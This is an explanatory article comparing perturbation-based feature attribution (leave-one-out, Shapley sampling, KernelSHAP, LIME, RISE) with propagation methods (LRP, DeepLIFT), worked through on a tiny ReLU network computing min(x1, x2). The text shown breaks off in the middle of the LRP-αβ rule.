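# Feature attribution by sampling subsets and by propagating contributions: what each shows about data and network parameters

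## What an attribution score measures

Feature attribution is a group of machine learning techniques for explaining single predictions. A trained model takes in many values, such as the pixels of a photograph or the letters of a DNA sequence, and returns a number, such as how strongly the model classifies the photograph as a cat. A feature attribution method gives each input value, or feature, a score for its contribution to that number. Most of the methods in common use date from the 2010s, when neural networks became very good at such tasks but it was still hard to tell which parts of a photograph had led to the result.

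The methods fall into two families. One removes some of the features, runs the model again and records how its output changes. The other divides the output among the features by working back through the network layer by layer. The two can give quite different scores for the same photograph.

### The predictor and its parts

The *predictor* is the trained model whose output someone wants to explain. It is a function f that takes an input x = (x1, …, xd) and returns f(x). In a neural network, f is made up of many small calculations, each done by a unit called a neuron. A neuron multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and another number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The weights and biases are the network's *parameters*, and after training they are the same for every input. The value a neuron produces is its *activation*,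 which depends on the input.

The nonlinear function is very often the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron with one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −10 computes ReLU(x − 10). Its activation stays at 0 until x reaches 10, and at x = 12 it is 2.

A classifier computes one raw number for each class, the *logit*, which a sigmoid or softmax function turns into a probability between 0 and 1. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, because the probability levels off near 0 and 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, builds this choice into its definition of f. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the logit is x1 + x2 and changes are measured from the point where both inputs are 0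 and the probability is 0.5. With x1 = 100 and x2 = 0, the probability rises to almost 1, and x1 gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. If x2 is also 100, the probability is still almost 1, so the two inputs share the same rise and each gets 0.25. The score of x1 has halved, although x1 adds as much to the logit as before. If one explains the logit instead, x1 scores 100 both times.

The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each input. The slope for x1 is the rate at which the output changes when x1 changes by a vanishingly small amount and the other inputs stay fixed. Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the parameters, to work out how to adjust each weight. In a University of Washington lecture, Lee (2022) describes propagation-based explanation as the same backward calculation used in training, but with slopes taken with respect to the inputs. This calculation produces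 a number for each pixel or letter, not for each weight.

### Nudging an input and removing it

One can ask how the output would change if an input moved slightly, or how much the input contributed compared with its absence. These sound alike, and in Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, there is an example about money that pulls them apart. A linear model predicts an investor's total capital after ten years from two investments:

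C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show where the next dollar should go. A dollar in the second investment brings in almost ten times as much as a dollar in the first, regardless of how much the investor has already put in. Now suppose that the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The first contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and the second 10 × 1,000 = $10,000, for a total capital of $115,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second contribution, a slip, since its own total requires 10,000.) The second investment has therefore contributed less so far, although it is the better place for the next dollar.

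Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the contributions a global one, but the terminology is not settled. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use "global" for an account of how a model behaves across a whole dataset, and by that usage both answers about the investor are local. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview of the field, credits Ancona with a later pair of terms, "sensitivity" for the effect of a nudge and "salience" for the effect compared with a baseline. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* classes the plain gradient as feature influence rather than attribution, because the slopes do not add up to the prediction.

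*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) compares two heatmaps that measure different things about the same photograph of a scooter. The first comes from sensitivity analysis, which uses slopes to show where small changes to the image would change the classifier's output. The second comes from the propagation method LRP and shows how much each pixel added to the score for "scooter". The LRP heatmap is less noisy, but that alone does not make it more accurate.

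The two questions are exactly linked. In the linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the contribution is the slope times the amount. In a nonlinear model the slope changes along the way, and Ancona and colleagues write the effect of removing one feature as its value times the *average* slope between zero and that value. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 10) has a slope of 1 at x = 12. But the function is flat for the first ten of the twelve units, so the average slope is 2/12 and the contribution is 12 × 2/12 = 2, the whole output. Multiplying the input by the slope at 12 would instead give a score of 12 for an output of 2. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same neuron to criticize this method, which assigns the missing −10 to the bias and makes the score of x jump from 0 to 10 as x passes 10,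 even though the output barely changes.

### Absence, totals and interactions

Comparing a feature with its absence takes more care than the investment example suggests, because a predictor built for two inputs will not run on one. Something has to replace the missing value. The *baseline* is the input that represents "feature absent", and a method measures contributions against it. Zero is the obvious baseline for money, and an all-black image is reasonable for white handwritten digits on black, but zero would be absurd for a patient's blood pressure. Choosing a baseline is a large enough problem to need separate treatment. Sarpong and Commey say that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

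An *attribution score* is the number a method gives one feature for its part in one prediction. An *attribution map* is the full set of scores, arranged in the same layout as the input. For an image, the map is also an image, often with red for pixels that raise the output and blue for pixels that lower it.

Many methods have a property called *completeness*, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) minus the output at the baseline. The investor's scores of 105,000 and 10,000 are complete because they add up to 115,000 and the output at the baseline is 0. Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic but a weak check on anything else, because it doesn't determine how the total is divided among the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule for a linear classifier that divides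 the prediction in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring its sign. The scores add up to the prediction, but they all have the same sign, so a pixel that counted against "cat" appears as evidence for it.

The split becomes hard when features *interact*, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Shrikumar and colleagues draw a small network whose output rises with the sum of its two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, nudging either one or setting it to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other input is enough to keep it at 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. No single score for each input can make the scores of every group add up to the effect of removing that group, because each input would need a score of 0 and the two scores would have to add up to 1.

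Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for the five methods they compare, which include both propagation and removal methods. The scores match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature is too few to record an interaction between features, so every method has to omit part of the interaction or divide it among the features by some convention. Much of the disagreement between attribution maps comes from these choices and would persist even if every computation were exact.

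### The two families

Occlusion is one of the simplest removal methods. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) developed it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether an image classifier had found the object in a picture or was relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and watched the output, which dropped when the square covered a region that mattered. Geneticists do much the same when they introduce virtual mutations into a DNA sequence one position at a time. The method is easy to understand but slow, because each new position requires another run of the network. The result also depends on how much one covers. In the maps that Ancona and colleagues made with squares of different sizes, the main subject stood out only with the larger ones.

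An older line of removal methods deals with interactions by removing features in many combinations. It borrows the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a way to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. Each member's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all possible joining orders. Treating features as the members gives each feature an attribution score. Among the methods that Covert and colleagues catalogue, Shapley Net Effects (2001) used the Shapley value to score features over a whole dataset, and IME (2009) used it for single predictions. Both trained separate models for the different subsets of features. A 2010 version of IME kept one model and averaged over replacement values for the missing features. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so practical versions sample them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model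 Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gathered this work into a framework called SHAP, now the best-known member of the family. *Subset sampling*, also called perturbation-based attribution, means scoring features by removing subsets of them and rerunning the predictor.

*Propagation*, or backpropagation-based attribution, grew out of the gradient. By 2013 researchers were drawing "saliency maps" of the slope at each pixel, which took a single backward pass through the network, however many pixels the image had. A slope measures how the output responds to a small change in a pixel, but Bach and colleagues wanted to measure how much each pixel contributed to the output. Their layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), published in July 2015, divides the output f(x) among the neurons that feed the output neuron, roughly in proportion to what each one supplied. It then divides each neuron's share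 in the same way, keeping the total the same from layer to layer, until it reaches the pixels. The paper defines LRP by constraints of this kind, which many different formulas, or propagation rules, can satisfy.

DeepLIFT followed in May 2016. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed that a ReLU which outputs zero also has a gradient of zero, even though its zero output may be informative. In their example, the output is 0.5 at the baseline and 0.1 at the input being explained. A ReLU that was active at the baseline has switched off, so the gradient is zero for both input features. DeepLIFT therefore calculates the difference between each activation and its value at the baseline, and propagates those differences back through the layers. The 2017 version added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, to catch interactions that the first version missed.

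Two reviews from 2026 describe how these methods use the network. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* places occlusion and SHAP among methods that treat the model as a black box and probe its input-output behaviour, and LRP among those that rely on information specific to the architecture. *Explainability in transformer-based models* describes LRP as bringing the network's architecture directly into the computation. Both descriptions are accurate, but the similar but broader claim that sampling reveals a prediction's sensitivity to the data while propagation reveals the network's parameters is only partly right.

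The word "data" is ambiguous because it could mean the single input being explained, the sample of other inputs that supplies replacement values, or the training examples. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which measures how the training examples shaped the model's behaviour. Sampling subsets of features does not measure this. "Sensitivity" is also an awkward word for what sampling measures, because a method that removes whole features measures their contributions, not the effect of a small change.

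Propagation uses both the weights and the activations at every step, and the activations depend on the input. Sampling methods never access the weights directly, but every rerun of the predictor uses all of them. The boundary between the two families is also not very firm. Lundberg and Lee show that LRP, DeepLIFT and the older Shapley methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and Shrikumar and colleagues, who introduced DeepLIFT, describe it as a fast approximation of Shapley values.

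### The minimum network

A network small enough to work through by hand makes these claims checkable. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

output = h1 − h2

For inputs that are not negative, the output is the smaller one, min(x1, x2). If x1 is larger, h2 equals x1 − x2, and subtracting it from x1 leaves x2. If x2 is larger, h2 is 0 and the output is x1. The parameters are the weights 1 and 0 into h1, 1 and −1 into h2, and 1 and −1 into the output, with every bias at zero. The design comes from Shrikumar and colleagues, whose version sends x1 directly to the output instead of through h1's ReLU. The two versions give the same output when x1 is not negative.

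The two inputs interact very strongly. Raising x1 from 5 to 6 leaves the output at 3 when x2 is 3, but raises it from 5 to 6 when x2 is 10.

The prediction to explain is the output of 3 for the input (5, 3), where h1 is 5 and h2 is 2. The first baseline is (0, 0), where h1, h2 and the output are all 0. A complete method's scores for x1 and x2 must therefore add up to 3.

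## Computing scores by sampling subsets of features

Scoring features by removal takes five steps: choose the units that can be removed, choose which subsets of them to keep, replace the rest with baseline values, run the predictor, and turn the outputs into a score for each unit. Leave-one-out, Shapley values, LIME and RISE differ mainly in which subsets they try and how they combine the outputs. The baseline also affects the scores a great deal, so it is always zero here, and any difference between the scores comes from the methods themselves.

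### Units and subsets

Single pixels are poor units to score because blanking one of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph rarely changes the output by a meaningful amount. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes the usual remedy of dividing the image into groups of pixels and scoring each group. This also saves computing time, because there are far fewer subsets of groups than of pixels. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the removal method LIME, which uses words as units for text and superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike, for images.

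The choice of unit limits what the scores can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular superpixels can't explain the prediction.

Once the units are settled, every subset S of them has a value v(S), the output when the features in S keep their own values and all the others take the baseline value. This is the *value function*. The minimum network has two features and therefore four subsets:

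| Features kept | Input | h1 | h2 | Output v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| x2 only | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A removal method with a zero baseline uses only the outputs 0, 0, 0 and 3. These would be the same if x1 were 500 instead of 5. The slopes at (5, 3) are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, but the method cannot compute them from these outputs.

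### Removing one unit at a time

The *leave-one-out score* is the drop in the output when a single feature is missing:

score of feature i = f(x) − v(all features except i)

Leave-one-out takes one run for the intact input and one for each feature. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, call this method occlusion and note that it does not satisfy completeness. In the minimum network, the output needs both features, so removing either one lowers it from 3 to 0. Each feature therefore gets full credit, a score of 3, and the scores add up to 6 for an output of 3.

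The scores can also add up to too little. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network, either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so both inputs score 0. Comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(0) reveals the error in both of these networks. This check is less reliable for a predictor with many features, because double-counted credit in one place can offset missing credit in another.

*Patch occlusion* is the version for images. It slides a square across the image in steps of a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and records the drop in the class score at each position. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64 × 64 square with a stride of 8, which requires 21 × 21 = 441 runs for a 224 × 224 image.

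In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus mapped both the drop in one class score and the most probable label at each position of their grey square. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the label was "pomeranian" for almost every position of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible.

The size of the square changes the map, and no size is correct. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tries sizes from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 for the class "tiger cat" and chooses 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. That choice is based on how the map looks rather than on any property of the predictor. Maps made with different sizes differ partly because of blurring and partly because of interactions between features. If a classifier can recognise a dog from either eye, a small square over one eye may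 leave the output unchanged, while a larger square that hides both lowers it. Comparing several sizes is worthwhile, because a region that stands out at only one of them is suspect.

### Averaging over orders

Shapley values deal with interactions by averaging the change that each feature makes on arrival over all possible orders. The minimum network has two orders:

- x1 first: the output stays at 0 when x1 arrives and rises to 3 when x2 arrives, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 3.
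- x2 first: x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 3.

Each feature's average is 1.5, and the two add up to the output of 3. The features get the same score despite their different values because the network outputs 0 when given only one of them.

The formula collects the orders that have the same features ahead of i:

φi = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, feature i comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. When it comes second, each of the other two features comes before it in half of those orders. The weights are therefore 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each subset with one feature and 1/3 for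 the subset with both.

Game theorists have shown that no other method satisfies a short list of requirements. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists them as efficiency (another name for completeness), symmetry, dummy and linearity. Symmetry requires equal scores for features that add the same amount to every subset, as x1 and x2 do here. Dummy requires a score of 0 for a feature that never changes the value, and linearity requires the scores for a sum of two value functions to be the sums of their separate scores. These requirements apply to the value function but don't determine how to define v(S). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that different definitions give very different results, all of which are Shapley values.

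Computing exact values for 20 features requires the output for 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets. At a millisecond per run, that takes about 17 minutes, and 30 features would take more than 12 days. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features.

*Permutation sampling* uses a random selection of orders instead of all of them:

1. Shuffle the features into a random order.
2. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their real values one at a time in that order, running the predictor after each switch.
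3. Credit each feature with the change in output that its switch produced.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

The outputs for the empty and full subsets are the same for every order, so each order of 20 features needs 19 new runs. A hundred orders take 1,902 runs, while computing the exact values takes more than a million.

Sampling orders introduces error into the scores. In the minimum network, each order gives x1 a credit of 0 or 3 with equal probability. The credits have a standard deviation of 1.5, so their average over n orders has a standard error of 1.5/√n, or 0.15 for 100 orders. If x2 comes first in 45 of the 100 orders, x1 scores 1.35 and x2 scores 1.65. If x2 comes first in 54 orders when the calculation is repeated, the scores are 1.62 and 1.38, which reverses the ranking although the predictor and input are the same. Checking completeness cannot reveal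 this error, because the credits from every order add up to 3 and so do both pairs of scores. The error shows up when the calculation is repeated with a new random seed. Reducing the standard error to 0.015 would take 10,000 orders.

One can also sample separately for each feature, as the older method IME does. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares this with walking through whole orders, which halves the number of runs, since each output serves two neighbouring features, and guarantees completeness. Separate sampling loses both advantages but allows more runs for the features whose credits vary most. Its scores need a correction to add up to the right total, and the standard correction divides the shortfall or excess equally among all the features.

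### Shapley values from a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gets to the same numbers by fitting a line. It approximates the value function with a simple additive model, in which every feature contributes a fixed amount whenever it is present:

u(S) = φ0 + the sum of φi over the features in S

It then chooses the φ's that minimise the weighted squared error

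Σ μ(S) · [ u(S) − v(S) ]²

where the weight, or kernel, is

μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

and C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With this kernel and all the subsets, the coefficients φi are exactly the Shapley values. Other kernels also lead to recognisable scores, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes, so the weighting determines what the regression measures.

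The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets. With 20 features, a subset of one feature or of 19 has a weight of 0.05, and a subset of ten has a weight of about 0.000001. For the empty and the full subset, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the additive model to match the predictor exactly on both subsets. Therefore φ0 = v(none), and the scores add up to f(x) − v(none). Software can build in these two constraints algebraically. It can also replace infinity with a large number such as a million, as *shapr* (2025), a paper on a package for R and Python, describes.

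For the minimum network, the constraints are φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 3. The two single-feature subsets each have a weight of 1/2 and an output of 0, so the quantity to minimise is ½φ1² + ½φ2². This is smallest when φ1 and φ2 are equal, so the scores are again 1.5 and 1.5. The fitted model predicts 1.5 for x1 alone and for x2 alone, but the true output in both cases is 0. These errors come from the interaction between x1 and x2, which an additive model cannot represent. They are easy to compute from runs the method has already made, but a map of the scores does not show them.

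With more features, KernelSHAP samples subsets, usually with probabilities proportional to the kernel, and always includes the empty and full subsets. Each run helps estimate every feature's score. The estimates approach the Shapley values as the sample grows towards all 2^d subsets.

### LIME and RISE

LIME came before KernelSHAP and also fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for sampled subsets. The main difference is the kernel. LIME gives the most weight to subsets that resemble the intact input and less to those that are further away:

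weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is a distance from the original input, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. LIME therefore gives nearly empty subsets the least weight, whereas KernelSHAP gives them a lot. LIME also keeps only a limited number of features, K, so that people can read the result. Ribeiro and colleagues chose these settings by judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* shows that the regression doesn't recover the Shapley values with these settings, so completeness can fail. An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), reported that the two kernels assign credit for nonlinear effects quite differently.

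Lin and colleagues show how much the width σ matters by working out two extreme cases. As σ grows, all subsets get equal weight, and LIME's scores become Banzhaf values, which average a feature's contribution equally over all subsets of the other features. As σ shrinks towards zero, only the intact input and the subsets with one feature missing still count, and the scores become leave-one-out scores. Lin and colleagues report that σ² defaults to 25 for text and 0.25 for images in LIME's popular implementation. Applying that kernel to all four subsets of the minimum network gives each feature a score of 1.52 with the text setting and 2.88 with the image setting. The same prediction therefore gets scores close to the Shapley value of 1.5 or the leave-one-out score of 3, depending on a setting that few users will look at. The defaults differ much less when there are more features. For 10 to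 25 features, Lin and colleagues found that all the defaults give scores close to the Banzhaf value.

Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting these explanations involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Drawing more samples also takes longer. In the 2016 LIME paper, explaining a prediction with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for the Inception image network.

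RISE does without a regression. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks, each of which keeps some regions and darkens the others to zero, and records the class probability for each masked image. A pixel's score is the average probability over the masks that kept it:

score of pixel λ = Σ f(image × Mk) · Mk(λ) / (N · E[M])

N is the number of masks, Mk(λ) is the value of mask k at that pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value. If pixels were switched on and off independently, the masks would contain sharp specks that can mislead a classifier, and there would be far too many possible masks. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones with equal probability, enlarge it smoothly to 224 × 224 and shift it by a random amount. The smoothing produces values between 0 and 1 at the edges of the regions, so, as Covert and colleagues note, the score is exactly an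 average over "kept" and "removed" only if one ignores the smoothing.

If RISE keeps each feature of the minimum network with probability one half, it gives x1 and x2 each a score of 1.5, the average of 0 and 3. These scores match the Shapley values only by coincidence, because RISE averages the outputs with a feature present and never subtracts the output without it. Adding 10 to the network's output would therefore raise both scores to 11.5 without changing any other method's scores. A third input that the network ignored would get 0.75, the average of all four outputs. The map is useful for comparing regions of one image, but the individual scores are not contributions.

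RISE can also be noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50, and some maps still showed background speckle, which they attributed partly to sampling. Their average scores varied much less. They tested each map by deleting pixels from the most to the least important and measuring the area under the curve of the falling probability, where lower is better. On ResNet50, RISE averaged 0.1076, against 0.1217 for LIME and 0.1421 for patch occlusion, and its average varied by only about 0.0005 over three repetitions. An average over many images can be that stable while the map of a single image still changes visibly. The test also removes pixels itself, so a good result mainly shows that RISE predicts the effects of removal well.

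### How close the estimates come

To compare estimators against exact Shapley values, Chen and colleagues used ensembles of 100 decision trees, for which a special algorithm computes those values quickly. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that evaluates each sampled subset together with its complement (the features left out) converged fastest. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that sample each feature separately and adapt the number of samples did better. Chen and colleagues suspected this was because adaptive methods can soon stop sampling features with little or no effect. When they tested this by adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, the performance of the adaptive methods declined least.

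Pairing subsets with their complements had worked well for years before anyone could say in general why. Fumagalli and colleagues supplied the explanation by splitting the value function into two parts:

odd part of v(S) = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2

even part of v(S) = [ v(S) + v(complement of S) ] / 2

They prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. In the minimum network, the odd part is −1.5 for the empty subset, 0 for either feature alone and 1.5 for both, so each feature adds exactly 1.5 in either order. The even part is 1.5, 0 and 1.5 for the same subsets, so adding the first feature lowers it by 1.5 and adding the second raises it by 1.5. These changes average to zero for each feature over the two orders, but they caused all of the noise in the 100-order estimate. Running each order along with its reverse removes that noise and gives 1.5 every time. With more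 features, some error remains because the odd part can also contain interactions.

Which sampling method is more efficient can depend on whether one counts samples or runs of the predictor. In an example with ten features, *Shapley Values* (2025) finds that paired permutation sampling varies less than paired KernelSHAP for the same number of samples. But each permutation sample takes 20 runs of the predictor and each KernelSHAP sample takes two, so the paper recommends KernelSHAP when the runs account for most of the computation.

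Newer estimators improve on both. Leverage SHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression but draws subsets differently. According to *RelShap* (2026), it allocates samples by subset size and then reweights the regression to compensate. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) reports that, if the outputs are bounded, on the order of d·log⁴d subsets for KernelSHAP and d·log²d for Leverage SHAP are enough to control the higher-order part of the error. These are growth rates and sufficient conditions, so they don't determine how many subsets a particular predictor needs. RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the sampled outputs instead of a linear function, then corrects for the trees' errors. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits only the odd part, including its most important interactions.

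Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on eight problems, with about 100 runs of the predictor per feature. The table gives the mean squared error on four of the problems, which include a language model (DistilBERT) and an image model (ViT16). It also gives the average rank among the eleven methods tested, taken over all eight problems.

| Method | DistilBERT, 14 features | ViT16, 16 features | NHANES health data, 79 features | Crime data, 101 features | Average rank |
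|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 0.0035 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.00062 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.00024 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.000058 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

The errors are only comparable within a column because the outputs have different scales. On the crime data, OddSHAP's error is about a twentieth of permutation sampling's. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so it would need roughly 20 times as many runs to match OddSHAP. RegressionMSR has a lower error than OddSHAP on both of the smaller problems in the table.

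All of these methods draw their subsets by a scheme fixed in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of subsets based on the outputs so far. It keeps a statistical model of the value function, including how uncertain each unseen output is, and runs the predictor on the pair that should reveal the most about the Shapley values. An earlier version could take hours or even days to make these choices, and ShapleyOG cuts that time by a factor of up to 1,634. Given the same total computing time, it has a lower average error than the best fixed schemes when the predictor takes at least a tenth of a second per run and a few thousand runs are enough.

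A lower error in any of these comparisons means a more accurate estimate of the Shapley value, but it doesn't mean that the scores describe interactions between features any better. The exact Shapley values for the minimum network, for example, are the same as those for a network that adds 1.5 for each feature.

### Only inputs and outputs

Every method in this section computes scores from a list of outputs v(S), without reading weights or activations. These methods therefore work on any predictor one can run, including one on somebody else's server. They are also a useful control for methods that use a network's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs RISE with 4,000 masks alongside such methods. If they do no better than RISE, access to the internals has not made them more faithful.

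The same property means that a sampled score can't say where in the network an effect arises. Suppose that someone builds the minimum network the other way round:

k1 = ReLU(x2)

k2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

output = k1 − k2

For non-negative inputs, this network also returns the smaller one, and its outputs for all four subsets are the same as before. Its neurons behave differently, though. In the original network, removing x2 from (5, 3) leaves h1 at 5 and raises h2 from 2 to 5, which cancels h1. In the reversed network, k2 stays at 0 and k1 falls from 3 to 0. For both networks, leave-one-out records a drop of 3, and the Shapley values are 1.5 and 1.5. Lin and colleagues show that every removal method gives the same scores to two networks that compute the same function, a property called *implementation invariance*. This is a strength for studying the function but a limitation for finding out which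 neurons carry it out.

The scores also don't show why training produced the effect. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. To find the reason, they had to look at the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Petsiuk and colleagues examined a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50 detected a cow, and their map highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that black sheep may have been rare in the training images, but the map can't confirm that.

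Zeiler and Fergus did connect occlusion to a specific part of the network. As they moved the grey square, they measured both the classifier's output and the activity of one group of neurons in the fifth layer, the group that responded most strongly to the image. In a photograph of a car, that group responded mainly to the lettering on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

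## Computing scores by propagating contributions backwards

Subset sampling reruns the predictor many times. Propagation runs it once and divides up the result. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, describes the procedure for LRP, and the other propagation methods follow much the same outline:

1. Run the network forwards on the input and store the activations.
2. Give the output neuron a score equal to the output, or to the output minus the baseline output.
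3. Divide each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it, using a propagation rule, and add up the shares that each neuron receives.
4. Repeat this layer by layer until the scores reach the inputs.

In a classifier, propagation starts from the logit of one class, with the other classes set to 0. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that one can also start from a class the network did not choose, to find the pixels that supported it. A pixel that raises every logit equally has no effect on the softmax probabilities, so Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting a pixel's mean contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class.

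### Dividing in proportion

The original LRP rule, now known as LRP-0, gives each neuron a share in proportion to what it supplied:

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j·w_jk / z_k ] · R_k

R_k is the score, or *relevance*, of neuron k, and a_j is the activation of neuron j in the layer below. The weight from j to k is w_jk, and z_k is the sum that neuron k computes before its ReLU, including its bias. Neuron j's share of R_k depends on the product a_j·w_jk, so it is 0 if either the activation or the weight is 0, however large the other is.

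In the minimum network with the input (5, 3), the output of 3 is made up of 5 from h1 and −2 from h2. The first step gives:

- h1: 5/3 × 3 = 5
- h2: −2/3 × 3 = −2

All of h1's sum came from x1, so x1 receives its whole relevance of 5. The sum in h2 was 5 − 3 = 2, and its relevance of −2 divides as follows:

- x1: 5/2 × (−2) = −5
- x2: −3/2 × (−2) = 3

The scores are 5 − 5 = 0 for x1 and 3 for x2. They add up to the output, but the whole score goes to x2, the smaller input, even though removing either input alone would reduce the output to 0.

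Bach and colleagues show that a neuron with bias b_k and input sum z_k, which includes the bias, passes on its relevance multiplied by (1 − b_k/z_k). For the neuron ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, the relevance is 2, the sum is 2 and the bias is −10, so x gets 2 × (1 + 5) = 12. The formula in *EVO-LRP* (2025) has no bias in the denominator, so it gives x a score of 2. Two programs that both implement "LRP-0" can therefore give scores that differ by a factor of six on a single neuron.

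Small sums are another difficulty. If a neuron's inputs supply 5 and −4.99, the sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 divides into 500 and −499. LRP-ε limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j·w_jk / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k)) ] · R_k

With ε = 0.1, the same neuron passes on about 45.5 and −45.4. These scores are less extreme, but they add up to only 0.09 because ε absorbs the rest. In the minimum network, ε = 1 gives x1 a score of 0.625 and x2 a score of 1.5, which add up to 2.125, while the output is 3. Samek and colleagues treat this loss as partly useful because it suppresses neurons whose inputs are weak or contradictory and makes the map less noisy.

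### Treating positive and negative contributions separately

The z+ rule avoids cancellation by counting only positive contributions:

R_j = Σ_k [ (a_j·w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (a_i·w_ik)⁺ ] · R_k

The superscript + means that negative values become 0, and i runs over the neurons that feed k. In the minimum network, h1 is the only positive contributor to the output, so it receives the whole 3 and passes it to x1. The scores are now 3 for x1 and 0 for x2, the reverse of the LRP-0 scores.

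In the reversed network, ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), the output is the same but the positive contribution comes from x2, so the z+ rule gives 0 to x1 and 3 to x2. The rule is therefore not implementation invariant. Its scores for the minimum network depend on how the network is wired and would be a poor guide to the function it computes. In deeper networks, z+ maps can also become almost independent of the parameters of later layers.

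LRP-αβ keeps the negative contributions but weights them separately:

R_j = Σ_k [ α·(a_j·w_jk)⁺ / Σ_i (a_i·w_ik)⁺ − β·(a_j·w_jk)⁻ / Σ_i (a_i·w_ik)⁻ ] · R_k

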